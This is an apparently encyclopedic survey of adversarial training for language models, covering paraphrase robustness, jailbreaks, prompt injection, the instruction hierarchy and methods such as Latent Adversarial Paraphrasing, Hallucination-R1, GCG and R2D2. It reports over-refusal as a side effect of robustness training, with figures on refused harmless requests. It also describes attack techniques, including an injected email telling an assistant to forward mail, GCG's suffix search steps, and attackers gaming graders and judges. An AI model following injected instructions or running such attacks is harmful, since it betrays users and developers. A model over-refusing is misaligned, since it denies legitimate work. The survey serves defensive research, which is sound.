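# Adversarial prompt search as training data for language models, and its effects on creativity and other abilities

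## How searching for failures produces training data

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It produces a response to a prompt from a person or a program. Developers first train it to predict text in an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests.

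Post-training relies mainly on two methods. In fine-tuning on examples, the developer supplies prompts with good responses and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make those responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies prompts and a way to score responses, either a program or another model. The model being trained writes several responses to each prompt, and the developer adjusts its weights to make the high-scoring ones more likely.

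Both methods work best on prompts that resemble the training set, and nobody can write down every prompt in advance. A model may answer a question correctly but get it wrong when the user phrases it differently, or refuse a dangerous request but comply when the same request appears in a piece of fiction. Adversarial search is an automated procedure that looks for the changes to a prompt on which a model does worst, and adversarial training feeds what the search finds back into post-training. The approach comes from image recognition, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) credits Goodfellow and colleagues and Madry and colleagues with laying its foundations there. Companies now use it to build commercial models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has used automated attackers in training each successive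 production model since GPT-5.2. Researchers disagree about how much this improves robustness, and about how much it causes models to refuse harmless requests, lose abilities and write with less variety.

### What counts as a good response

A perturbation is a change to a prompt that may affect the model's behaviour. It can be a rewording, some added text, or a shift in the numbers that represent the prompt inside the network. How the model should respond depends on who made the change and why.

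A model should answer an ordinary question equally well when a user rewords it. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, tested this on ChatGPT and six open models. They wrote ten paraphrases of each query in a small benchmark and reported the worst, best and average performance over all eleven wordings. Larger models did better on average but were no less sensitive to wording. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), which studies the same problem in clinical models, cites differences of up to 45% between equivalent prompts on this benchmark, most of which an average over wordings hides.

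A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. The adversary is the user, who typically rewords the request, uses role-play or approaches the forbidden subject indirectly. The model should refuse, or give only the safe part of the answer.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that its developer or user did not authorise. In a direct injection, the user types the text, for example to get a customer-service model to break a rule that its developer set. In an indirect injection, the text is in something the model reads while working. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a mailbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger. The assistant should ignore that instruction but not refuse the task, because the user's request is legitimate. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks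 via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the main difference from jailbreaking, where the developer often wants the model to refuse.

When instructions conflict, OpenAI's models rank them by source. System messages from the model's maker come first, then messages from the developer, then those from the user, then the output of tools such as a web search. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes this "instruction hierarchy" as a procedure that starts with all possible responses and narrows them rank by rank, from highest to lowest. If a rank's instructions would leave no possible responses, the model ignores those instructions.

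People use these terms differently. A report by NIST, the US standards agency, treated jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompt injection, and Willison, in *adversarial machine learning*, calls this a misclassification. The two can overlap in practice. If a developer writes the safety policy into the system message, a jailbreak becomes a conflict between system and user, and training on the hierarchy can help against both jailbreaking and prompt injection. But the good response, which goes into the training data, still differs between the two.

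### The worst-case objective

Ordinary fine-tuning makes the average loss small on prompts as they stand. Adversarial training makes it small on prompts after an adversary has altered each one as harmfully as the rules allow. Madry and colleagues gave this aim its standard form in 2018, which *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) sets out for numerical inputs. Adapted to prompts, it reads:

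$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(x\oplus\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the response it should get, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of these pairs. The perturbation is $\delta$, the perturbed prompt is $x\oplus\delta$, and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations allowed for $x$. The model $f_\theta$ has weights $\theta$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the model's output gets further from $y$. The inner $\max$ picks the allowed perturbation with the highest loss, $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over the pairs, and the outer $\min$ selects the weights that make the average as small as possible.

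For an image, $\oplus$ is addition and $\Delta$ usually limits how much the pixel values may change. For text, the work is mainly in choosing $\Delta$ and $y$. When the goal is consistency across wordings, $\Delta(x)$ contains the rewordings of a question that keep its meaning, and $y$ is the answer. For resistance to jailbreaks, $\Delta(x)$ contains the ways to disguise a harmful request, and $y$ is a refusal or a safe partial answer. For resistance to indirect injection, $\Delta(x)$ contains any text an attacker could put in the one email or web page they control, and $y$ is the completed task.

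The inner maximum is hard to find. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) points out that the problem is nonconcave for modern networks, so a search can get stuck on a perturbation that is bad but not the worst. With images, taking repeated small steps in whichever direction raises the loss still works well, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as the most common and most effective strategy. Words can't be changed in small steps, so for text the search has to either try out whole texts or make small changes to the network's internal numbers instead. In both cases the loss it finds is at most the true worst-case loss, so a low value can mean either that the model is robust or that the search was weak.

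The cheap alternative is random augmentation: generate some rewordings, without checking which ones cause trouble, and train on those. Suppose that a question has 20 acceptable rewordings and the model answers 18 of them correctly. Its average score is 90%. Its worst-case score is 0, because one failing wording is enough. A developer who draws three of the 20 at random will include a failing one only 28% of the time:

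$$1-\frac{18\cdot 17\cdot 16}{20\cdot 19\cdot 18}\approx 0.28$$

If a model fails on two of a prompt's 20 rewordings and a developer draws three at random, about 72% of the time the model already handles all three, and training on them does little for the two it gets wrong. The developer would need to draw 14 to have a better than 90% chance of catching a failure. Real prompts have far more than 20 rewordings, and if one in a thousand fails, three random draws find a failure about 0.3% of the time. A search guided by the model's own errors can concentrate on the region where they occur.

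That argument assumes a good search, and actual searches may fall short. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) compared the two approaches on rewordings. It measured how often a judge model preferred the trained model's response to GPT-4's on the worst wording of each question. For Llama-3-8B, the rate was 1.44% after ordinary fine-tuning, 1.77% with random paraphrases added and 1.99% with the paper's worst-case method. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 0.01%, 1.64% and 1.59%. The benchmark has only 100 questions, so these gaps are too small to rank random paraphrases against worst-case training. The case for searching is probably stronger with jailbreaks and injections, where an opponent chooses the wording and can keep trying until something works.

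### From a found failure to a training example

Most systems repeat a version of the same loop. They search for a perturbation, check that it is valid, judge whether the model failed, attach a target response or a reward, mix the result with ordinary data, train the model, and search again. In the system of Guo and colleagues, for example, each task consists of a protected instruction (never reveal this PIN, or always output valid JSON), an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short Python program that checks the response.

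The search fills the slot with a message written by an attacker, a language model without safety guardrails. The attacker reads the protected instruction and proposes a message meant to make the defender, the model in training, break it. A tool inserts the message, runs the defender and returns the Python program's verdict, and the attacker revises. When the attacker stops or runs out of calls, it submits its final message. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers as versions of this cycle. A search can be too weak to find the failures that exist, or it can find one trick and keep using it. Wallace and colleagues often saw the second problem when they trained an attacker against a single defender. The training set then fills with variants of one idea, so its strategy coverage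 (the number of distinct kinds of attack in it) stays small.

The validity check keeps the search inside $\Delta$. If a paraphrase changes the meaning of a prompt, the correct answer changes too, and training the model to give the old answer makes the model worse. For injections, Wallace and colleagues let the attacker edit only material that a real outsider could plausibly control, typically a single tool result. Automatic checks look for violations, and an invalid attack earns a reward of 0. Attackers exploit whatever these checks miss. In one case, the protected instruction forbade Unicode symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading program counted as a violation, although no reasonable reader of the rule would. Guo and colleagues warn of a related trick, in which the attacker makes the task harder, for instance by turning a simple count into a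 count of thousands of words. The defender then fails because of the added difficulty, regardless of whose instructions it follows.

Judging a failure is easy when a program can do it and surprisingly hard otherwise. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels on responses that open models gave to harmful requests, most of them under attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, the probability that one of the judges scored a harmful response above a harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where guessing gives 0.5. The test was harsh because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. But the flagged responses are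 the ones that matter for training, because they determine which prompts enter the data as failures. A bad judge adds failures that never happened to the data, and an attacker rewarded by the judge can learn to fool the judge instead of the defender. In one comparison, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt had the highest measured success, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

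Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by using only tasks that Python can grade. That excludes jailbreaks, where people may disagree about whether a response is harmful. Some of the benefit still carried over to safety. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe responses on OpenAI's safety tests fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

Once the search finds a failure, fine-tuning on examples also requires a good response to the prompt, written by a person or a model. Reinforcement learning requires only a score for whatever the defender writes. With either method, if every training prompt that mentions a password is an attack, the model can score well by refusing whenever the word appears. Guo and colleagues therefore include harmless requests that the attacker has rewritten to look forbidden, such as a request for a password that is not confidential, and count refusing them as a failure.

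Mixing in ordinary data protects abilities that the attacks never exercise. Guo and colleagues included a small set of ordinary tasks, such as tool use and writing, when they trained GPT-5-Mini. Its scores on difficult science and mathematics questions stayed the same or rose slightly. However, its win rate in ordinary chat against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%, and a user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The mixture seems to have protected exam-style ability better than conversation.

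Once training changes the model's weights, the old attacks no longer show where it is weak. Guo and colleagues therefore generate new attacks at every training step against the current defender. Their attacker is never trained, but its attacks get harder over time because the feedback comes from a defender that keeps improving. This takes a lot of compute, since producing each new training prompt requires running the defender many times. Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who searched again could break defences that had been trained, roughly speaking, on a fixed collection of attacks. They compare this with image models, where training gave meaningful robustness only when the perturbations were optimised during training, and only against the kinds of perturbation the search covered.

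### Measuring robustness

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its goal, or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt does so within a stated number of tries. The two can differ enormously. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini before and after training, with a bounty for successes:

| Model | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt | Success per task |
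|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
| After training | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% |

The figures in the first row are consistent with each other, since 33 independent attempts at 1.5% each would succeed at least once about 39% of the time. The rate per attempt matters for an attacker who can plant one email and never learns the result, while the rate per task matters for one who can query the model repeatedly. A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

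A static attack uses text fixed before the test, whereas an adaptive attacker revises the text in response to how the defended model behaves. Nasr and colleagues applied adaptive attacks to 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved success rates above 90% against the majority. A study by He and colleagues found a smaller gap: averaged over several defences and two models, the highest success rate was 15.8 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks than for static ones. Part of that difference may come from the choice of cases, since they ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had picked as vulnerable. Even a strong adaptive test can show that a defence is broken but not that it is secure, because a different attacker or a larger budget might still break it.

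Two further measures cover legitimate use. Benign utility is how often the model completes ordinary tasks when nobody is attacking, and false refusal is how often it refuses harmless requests. For injections, He and colleagues also measure how often the model completes the user's task during an attack.

These measures are necessary because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, for both jailbreaks and injected instructions, but has a benign utility of zero. Such a model is also perfectly consistent across rewordings, so tests of wording score the quality of the worst answer instead of only checking that the answers agree.

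Milder versions of this model are easy to produce by accident. Guo and colleagues repeated their training without the tasks that penalise false refusal. Average robustness rose from 0.941 to 0.957, but the score for handling permitted requests fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613. The second model would look better if only robustness were measured. To guard against this, Wallace and colleagues reward the defender both for resisting the attack and for finishing the original task. None of these measures would detect a loss of output diversity, in which a model's responses to the same open-ended prompt become more alike, so that requires separate tests.

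## Training on the worst rewording of a question: Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing

A person who gets a poor answer from a language model can often get a better one by rewording the request, even if the first wording was clear and not meant as an attack. Once developers find such a failure, they can easily turn it into training data, because a good response to one wording can usually serve as the target for the others. Finding the wordings that cause failures is harder.

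### How much wording matters

Cao and colleagues' benchmark, RobustAlpaca, contains 100 requests, each in eleven wordings. GPT-4 wrote the rewordings, and people checked and corrected them. For each wording, GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's response is better than its own, so 50% means the two are equally good. The worst-case score is the average, over all requests, of the lowest of the eleven probabilities, and the best-case score is the average of the highest.

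Llama-2-70B-chat scored 54.9% in the best case, 29.2% on average and 9.4% in the worst case. ChatGPT scored 39.9%, 20.0% and 5.4%. These gaps depend on how many wordings the test includes. Llama-2-70B-chat's worst-case score was 17.5% with three wordings per request and 14.0% with five. The scores also do not separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between responses, since eleven sampled responses to one unchanged prompt would include a worst one too.

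*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the sensitivity to wording in earlier studies came from rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong if it has an unexpected form. Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates under the usual automatic scoring, but only 0.005 when a language model judged the answers. RobustAlpaca already uses a model as judge, so this objection doesn't apply to it directly. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 300 questions. For 73% of the questions, the answer was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12, while for the other 27%, whether the model answered correctly depended on the template.

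A stable average can hide these changes, because a wording that makes a model miss one question may help it answer another. In tests on four models, Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, attributed 54% of the variability on individual examples to the interaction between wording and example. A single template was rarely the best or the worst for every example.

It is unclear whether larger models are less sensitive to rewording. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models and found that scale and fine-tuning both reduce sensitivity, but *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) found larger models less stable than smaller ones of the same family. Fairly recent commercial models are still sensitive to rewording. On equivalent forms of 50 mathematical theorems, *FormInv* (2026) reports a consistency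 rate of 74% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Cao and colleagues looked for a feature shared by bad wordings, which would let developers filter or rewrite them, but didn't find one. The Llama models they tested agreed on the worst wording for only 2% of requests. The predictability of a prompt's text to a model was only weakly related to the quality of its response. When Llama-2-70B-chat was asked which of two wordings would help it respond better, it was right 53% of the time, and 59% when the pair was the best and the worst wording.

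One remedy that did work without training was to combine the model's next-word probabilities over all eleven wordings and produce a single response. Llama-2-70B-chat then scored 31.4% whichever wording the user chose, slightly above its old average, but the method multiplied the computation required and lowered the 13B model's average from 24.0% to 17.3%. Training models to match their own outputs across paraphrases did worse, and the worst-case score fell for two of the three models.

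### Searching in the hidden space

Fu and Barez proposed Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, which avoids writing paraphrases. It relies on a language model's hidden states. These are long lists of numbers that the model produces from a prompt and transforms layer by layer. Two prompts are close together in the space of hidden states if their hidden states are similar.

The researchers first looked at where bad paraphrases lie in a model's hidden states. They ran the RobustAlpaca requests through Llama-2-13B-chat, took the hidden state of each prompt's last token (a word or piece of a word) after layer 20 of 40, and scored the responses with a separate reward model. The worst paraphrase of a request was further from the original than the paraphrases were, on average, from each other. Across requests, the distance to the worst paraphrase had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the drop in response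 quality.

Fu and Barez's conclusion that distance can indicate the worst wording seems too strong. The correlation is across different requests, so it doesn't show that the most distant paraphrase of a given request is the one that fails. The comparison of distances is also uneven because GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases but not the originals. An original may therefore lie further from all of its paraphrases than they lie from each other. In their earlier search, Cao and colleagues used a small network to rank paraphrases by their hidden states, and it did little better than chance.

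The method itself has two loops. It starts with a request $x$ and a good response $y$. The model processes $x$ up to layer $l$, and the algorithm adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the hidden states before the remaining layers run. Let $J_0$ be the model's loss on $y$ without the perturbation and $J_\delta$ the loss with it. The inner loop holds the model's weights fixed and looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad |J_\delta-J_0|\le\epsilon .$$

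The method therefore makes the shift as large as possible while keeping the good response about as likely as before. This constraint is a proxy for preserving the request's meaning. Fu and Barez reason that a true paraphrase rarely raises the loss on the good response by much, so a shift that barely changes the loss probably corresponds to a request with the same meaning.

To enforce the constraint, the algorithm turns it into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$ and minimises

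$$-\lVert\delta\rVert_2+\lambda\big(|J_\delta-J_0|-\epsilon\big).$$

It alternates between a gradient step on $\delta$ and an update to $\lambda$. The weight rises when the perturbation pushes the loss beyond the limit and falls when there is room to spare. The outer loop then freezes $\delta$ and changes the model's weights $\theta$ to make the good response more likely despite the shift:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,J_\delta\,].$$

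The training run mixes these steps with ordinary fine-tuning on unperturbed requests.

The inner search in Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing looks for the largest perturbation that keeps the loss close to normal, whereas the standard worst-case objective looks for the perturbation with the highest loss. If the constraint holds, the model does almost as well on the perturbed request as on the original, so the outer loop has little to correct. An earlier method, latent adversarial training, does search for harmful perturbations, and researchers have mostly used it, like other embedding attacks, against jailbreaks. But it limits only the size of the perturbation, so the request may no longer mean the same thing.

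The learned shifts also seem small next to real paraphrases. In Fu and Barez's plotted Llama-3-8B runs, the length of $\delta$ stays below about 0.35, whereas the distances they measured between real prompts in Llama-2-13B-chat were roughly 10 to 35. This comparison is rough because the two models' hidden spaces may have different scales, but it gives some reason to doubt that the perturbations cover the region where bad paraphrases lie.

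### What the training changed

Fu and Barez trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on the preferred responses from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions and rated responses, adjusting only a small set of added weights. The baselines were ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with 10,000 extra paraphrases, training for consistent outputs across those paraphrases, and latent adversarial training. GPT-4o-mini compared the responses with GPT-4's. They also ran Llama-2-13B, but on only 40 of the 100 requests. The table gives the average score, then the worst-case score, in percent.

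| Training method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.39 / 1.44 | 12.62 / 0.01 | 13.24 / 0.04 |
| Extra paraphrases | 13.75 / 1.77 | 12.38 / 1.64 | 13.34 / 2.50 |
| Consistent outputs | 11.64 / 3.09 | 10.50 / 1.00 | 12.99 / 1.36 |
| Latent adversarial training | 14.98 / 2.04 | 12.06 / 1.38 | 13.81 / 2.50 |
| Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing | 15.48 / 1.99 | 14.05 / 1.59 | 14.08 / 4.01 |

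Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing has the highest average in each column, but on Llama-3-8B it leads ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.09 points, and two other methods had better worst-case scores. Its worst-case advantage is clearest on Llama-2-13B, where the sample is smallest. On the original wordings, the score fell from 15.1% to 12.6% for Llama-3-8B and rose from 7.9% to 11.1% for Mistral-7B.

A second set of runs on Llama-3-8B gives an idea of how noisy these figures are. In these runs, Fu and Barez removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The full method scored 17.94% on average and 4.98% in the worst case, compared with 15.48% and 1.99% in the main results. Fu and Barez don't explain the difference, and the worst-case gap is larger than any between methods in the main Llama-3-8B results. Within the second set, removing the loss constraint cut the worst-case score to 1.56%.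 Removing the ordinary fine-tuning cut it to 0.30% and the average to 11.42%, so the ordinary data was probably essential.

The largest gain came after a further round of training on preferences between responses. The model trained first with Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing averaged 31.5%, against 24.6% for the one trained first with ordinary fine-tuning. Its best-case score was ten points higher, but its worst-case score was only 0.3 points higher (5.1% against 4.8%). The gap between its best and worst wordings was 66 points, against 56 for the other model, so the method seems to have improved this model overall without making it less sensitive to wording.

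Training with Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing barely changed the models' scores on other benchmarks. Average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and common sense went from 59.9% to 60.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 58.7% to 58.4% for Mistral-7B. Llama-3-8B's score on MT-bench, a test of two-turn conversation, went from 4.69 to 4.67 out of 10.

### Learning from the majority answer

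Training on real text avoids the question of whether a shift in a model's hidden states corresponds to a paraphrase. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained models on real prompt templates without using the correct answers. They reasoned that a model's most common answer across wordings is more likely to be right than its other answers.

The model answers each example under every available template (4 to 15, depending on the dataset). If it gives the same answer under more than half of them, that answer becomes the training label for all of them. Otherwise, the algorithm skips the example. A second part of the loss selects the templates under which the model chose the majority answer most confidently, and pulls its probabilities under the other templates towards those. Training thus corrects the model under templates where its answer differed from the majority,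 but doesn't search for new wordings.

Hejabi and colleagues tested this on 11 classification datasets, for tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or choosing the right ending for a story. They measured agreement, the probability that two randomly chosen templates lead to the same answer, and the F1 score, a 0-to-100 measure of accuracy. For Qwen2.5-3B, agreement rose by an average of 11.6 points and F1 by 8.9. The majority label accounted for nearly all of these gains, since without the second part of the loss they were 11.7 and 8.4 points. Llama-3.2-3B gained 14.2 points in agreement and 8.0 in F1.

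When the majority is wrong, the method makes the model more consistent in its mistake. On a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Llama-3.2-3B's agreement rose from 59.5% to 65.1% while its F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8. Qwen2.5-3B also got slightly worse as its agreement rose.

Hejabi and colleagues also tested whether the gains carried over to other tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on one dataset and tested it on the others, for 80 combinations in all. F1 rose in 74 of them and agreement in 64. Training on some templates also helped with templates the model had not seen. These results are encouraging but narrow, because all the tasks are English classification and none tests conversation, writing or general knowledge.

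Other evidence on transfer is less favourable. Sadrieh compared several training methods under the same conditions, including one that penalises a model when its output probabilities differ between wordings. This penalty produced consistency on tasks like the training tasks but not on others. Sadrieh did not test Flip-Flop Consistency, whose majority labels may transfer better than such a penalty.

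Sadrieh also suggests why training on many wordings so often raises scores without making them steadier. Each wording of an example pushes the model's weights in a slightly different direction. For 57% of the weights, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total update. Keeping only the pushes in the majority direction for each weight nearly halved the variance on individual examples when the whole network was trained, with little loss of accuracy. Simply training on more wordings gave the highest accuracy but no reliable drop in variance.

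### A model that writes difficult paraphrases

*Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to adversarial search in actual text. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to reword factual questions so that another Qwen2.5-3B model gets them wrong. The second model had answered all of the roughly 7,000 training questions correctly in their original form, so a wrong answer after rewording indicates that it failed to use knowledge it could use before.

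The writer trains by reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first, it proposes several paraphrases of a question, and DeepSeek-V3 judges whether each one keeps the meaning. A paraphrase scores 0 if it changes the meaning. Otherwise it scores 1, plus up to 1 more for differing from the other proposals, because without this bonus the writer could score well by nearly copying the question. In the second stage, the answering model also answers each paraphrase. If the answer is still correct, the paraphrase scores 0. If it's wrong, the paraphrase gets 1 or 2 extra points, depending on how wrong the answer is. Without the first stage, the writer would change the meaning so often that it would rarely score above 0 in the second.

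On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, one paraphrase per question from the trained writer turned 48% of Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 33% for the untrained writer. Part of this gain came from better paraphrasing, because a wrong answer counts only if the paraphrase keeps the question's meaning, and the share of paraphrases that did so rose from 65% to 87%. Dividing the error rate by this share suggests that a valid paraphrase caused an error about 51% of the time before training and 55% after. By the same rough calculation, the rise was larger against Llama-3.1-8B, from 53% to 63%. Against Qwen2.5-7B, prompting the much larger DeepSeek-V3 to write the paraphrases worked about as well as using the trained writer.

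Stronger models failed less often. Of the questions GPT-5 had originally answered correctly on SimpleQuestions, the dataset that supplied the training questions, it got 10% wrong after one paraphrase and 26% wrong on at least one of five paraphrases. Errors by the judge could inflate the second figure. If the judge wrongly accepted 5% of paraphrases, and these errors were independent, 23% of sets of five would include at least one paraphrase that changed the question's meaning. The paraphrases are also harder than most users' wording, because the instructions for writing them suggest double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language.

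To see whether the finds work as training data, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the paraphrases, paired with the correct answers. They then tested it on eight new paraphrases of each question, discarding any that changed the meaning:

| Test questions | Model | Right on an average paraphrase | Right on all | Right on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | Before | 21.2% | 6.1% | 38.3% |
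| SimpleQuestions | After | 26.4% | 16.9% | 35.4% |
| PopQA | Before | 14.3% | 3.8% | 24.3% |
| PopQA | After | 17.0% | 8.1% | 23.0% |

The share of questions that the model got right under every wording nearly tripled on SimpleQuestions and doubled on PopQA, which supplied no training data. The gains were similar when other models wrote the test paraphrases, so the model had not just learned one paraphraser's style. But the share it got right under at least one wording fell. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that training made the model use its knowledge more reliably without adding much knowledge. The drop matters to someone who asks a question in several ways and can recognise the right answer.

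This is a much larger effect on worst-case performance than Fu and Barez found, though the two tests have little in common. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the adversarial search, because the baseline is Qwen3-8B before any fine-tuning. A model trained on the original questions or on ordinary paraphrases might have improved too. Both test sets consist of short factual questions, so the experiment doesn't show how training affected the model's other abilities.

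### When wording should change the response

All of these methods assume that rewording a prompt doesn't change the right response. This is nearly always true for factual questions, since a country's capital is the same however someone asks for it. It is also true when the change only adds text that the model should ignore. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) adds misleading cues or jailbreak text to a prompt and trains the model to respond as it did to the clean version.

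Open-ended requests are different because people choose words for more than their literal content. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025) collects sentences that are close in meaning but differ in effect, such as "He died" and "He passed away". A model writing a condolence letter should probably take that difference into account. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) offers a sharper test, using messages in which a user presents something they have made. The messages end identically, and only the opening words indicate whether the user is sharing the work or asking for a critique. A model that gave the same response to both would be consistent, but its response to one of them would be wrong.

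RobustAlpaca mixes factual and open-ended requests. Cao and colleagues give as a typical example a request for a narrative that brings to life a curious five-year-old boy who hates rules. A paraphrase that asked the model to "describe" the boy would keep all the facts, but a short character sketch would then be a reasonable response. The human reviewers may have caught changes this large, but smaller shifts in tone or emphasis are harder to rule out.

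The scoring makes this worse. When Fu and Barez compare a response with GPT-4's, the judge model assesses both against the original request, even if the tested model saw a paraphrase. A response can therefore lose because it correctly followed a nuance of the paraphrase. Such cases may account for some of the gap between the best and worst wordings, and training that closed the gap completely would also remove some legitimate responsiveness to wording.

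The loss constraint in Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing doesn't guarantee that the shift preserves a request's meaning either. It checks whether one recorded response remains likely after the shift. This is a fair test for a factual question, but a story request has many good responses, and the recorded one could stay likely even if the shift corresponded to a request for a darker or funnier story. The outer loop would then train the model to write the recorded story anyway.

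For open-ended requests, it is better to train a model to answer every wording equally well than to require the same content each time, which is a stricter demand. Rewarding each response for how well it answers the wording the model saw would let two different stories score equally well, whereas fine-tuning the model towards one response for all wordings would not. A developer could also add pairs of prompts in which a small change of wording should change the response, and penalise the model when it misses the change, much as Guo and colleagues penalise false refusals. Neither Fu and Barez nor Yu and colleagues included such pairs, and Hejabi and colleagues say their method may need adapting for open-ended text. The wording of a creative request can affect how original the result is, but none of the three experiments measured whether the trained models still respond to it.

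## Training against gradient-found prompts: R2D2 and embedding attacks

The failures in the previous section came from ordinary questions that happened to be worded in ways the model handled poorly. In a jailbreak search, the attacker seeks a specific forbidden response and can measure how likely the model is to give it. An attacker with the model's weights can also compute a gradient, which estimates how small changes to the input would affect that likelihood.

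Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used this idea to build an attack called greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG. They doubted that training models against such attacks would be enough. They noted that developers almost never use adversarial training in image recognition, because it takes a lot of computation, makes models worse at their ordinary task and usually protects against only a narrow class of attacks. Experiments on language models have since shown all three problems, though how much ordinary performance drops depends a lot on the kind of model.

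### Greedy coordinate gradient search

GCG leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix, a string of tokens that usually looks like gibberish. The search adjusts the suffix until the model is likely to open its reply with a target string $t$, which agrees to the request and restates it. A model that starts this way tends to go on and give the forbidden content. The target has to restate the request because otherwise a suffix could succeed just by changing the subject to something harmless. For a prompt $x$, the attacker's loss is

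$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\log p(t\mid x),$$

where $p(t\mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces $t$.

With a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 ways to replace a single token, and running the model on all of them at every step would be hopeless. GCG uses the gradient to shorten the list. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position in the suffix. This gives a rough estimate of how much each possible replacement would lower the loss.
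2. Keep the most promising replacements at each position.
3. Draw a random batch of these swaps and run the model on each one to get its exact loss.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss, and repeat.

The exact check is necessary because a gradient is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, works almost the same way but chooses in advance which position to change at each step. It got an open model to produce the exact target string in 25% of cases, compared with 88% for GCG. Suffixes that Zou and colleagues optimised on small open models also worked on some commercial models of the time. They succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% of the time on Claude.

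The exact checks also make GCG slow. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that it takes 20 minutes per prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 (a data-centre GPU). Training needs fresh attacks throughout, and at that rate, generating eight prompts from scratch for each of 500 training steps would take more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

### R2D2 and its results by type of attack

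Mazeika and colleagues reduced this computation with Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2. It maintains a pool of 180 attack prompts and keeps improving them as the model changes, instead of starting each one from scratch. Each training step draws eight prompts from the pool, runs five GCG steps on each against the current model, and updates the model's weights. Every 50 steps, the algorithm resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. The full run of 500 steps took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

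Each update minimises the sum of three losses. Two of them apply to the attack prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}=-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x).$$

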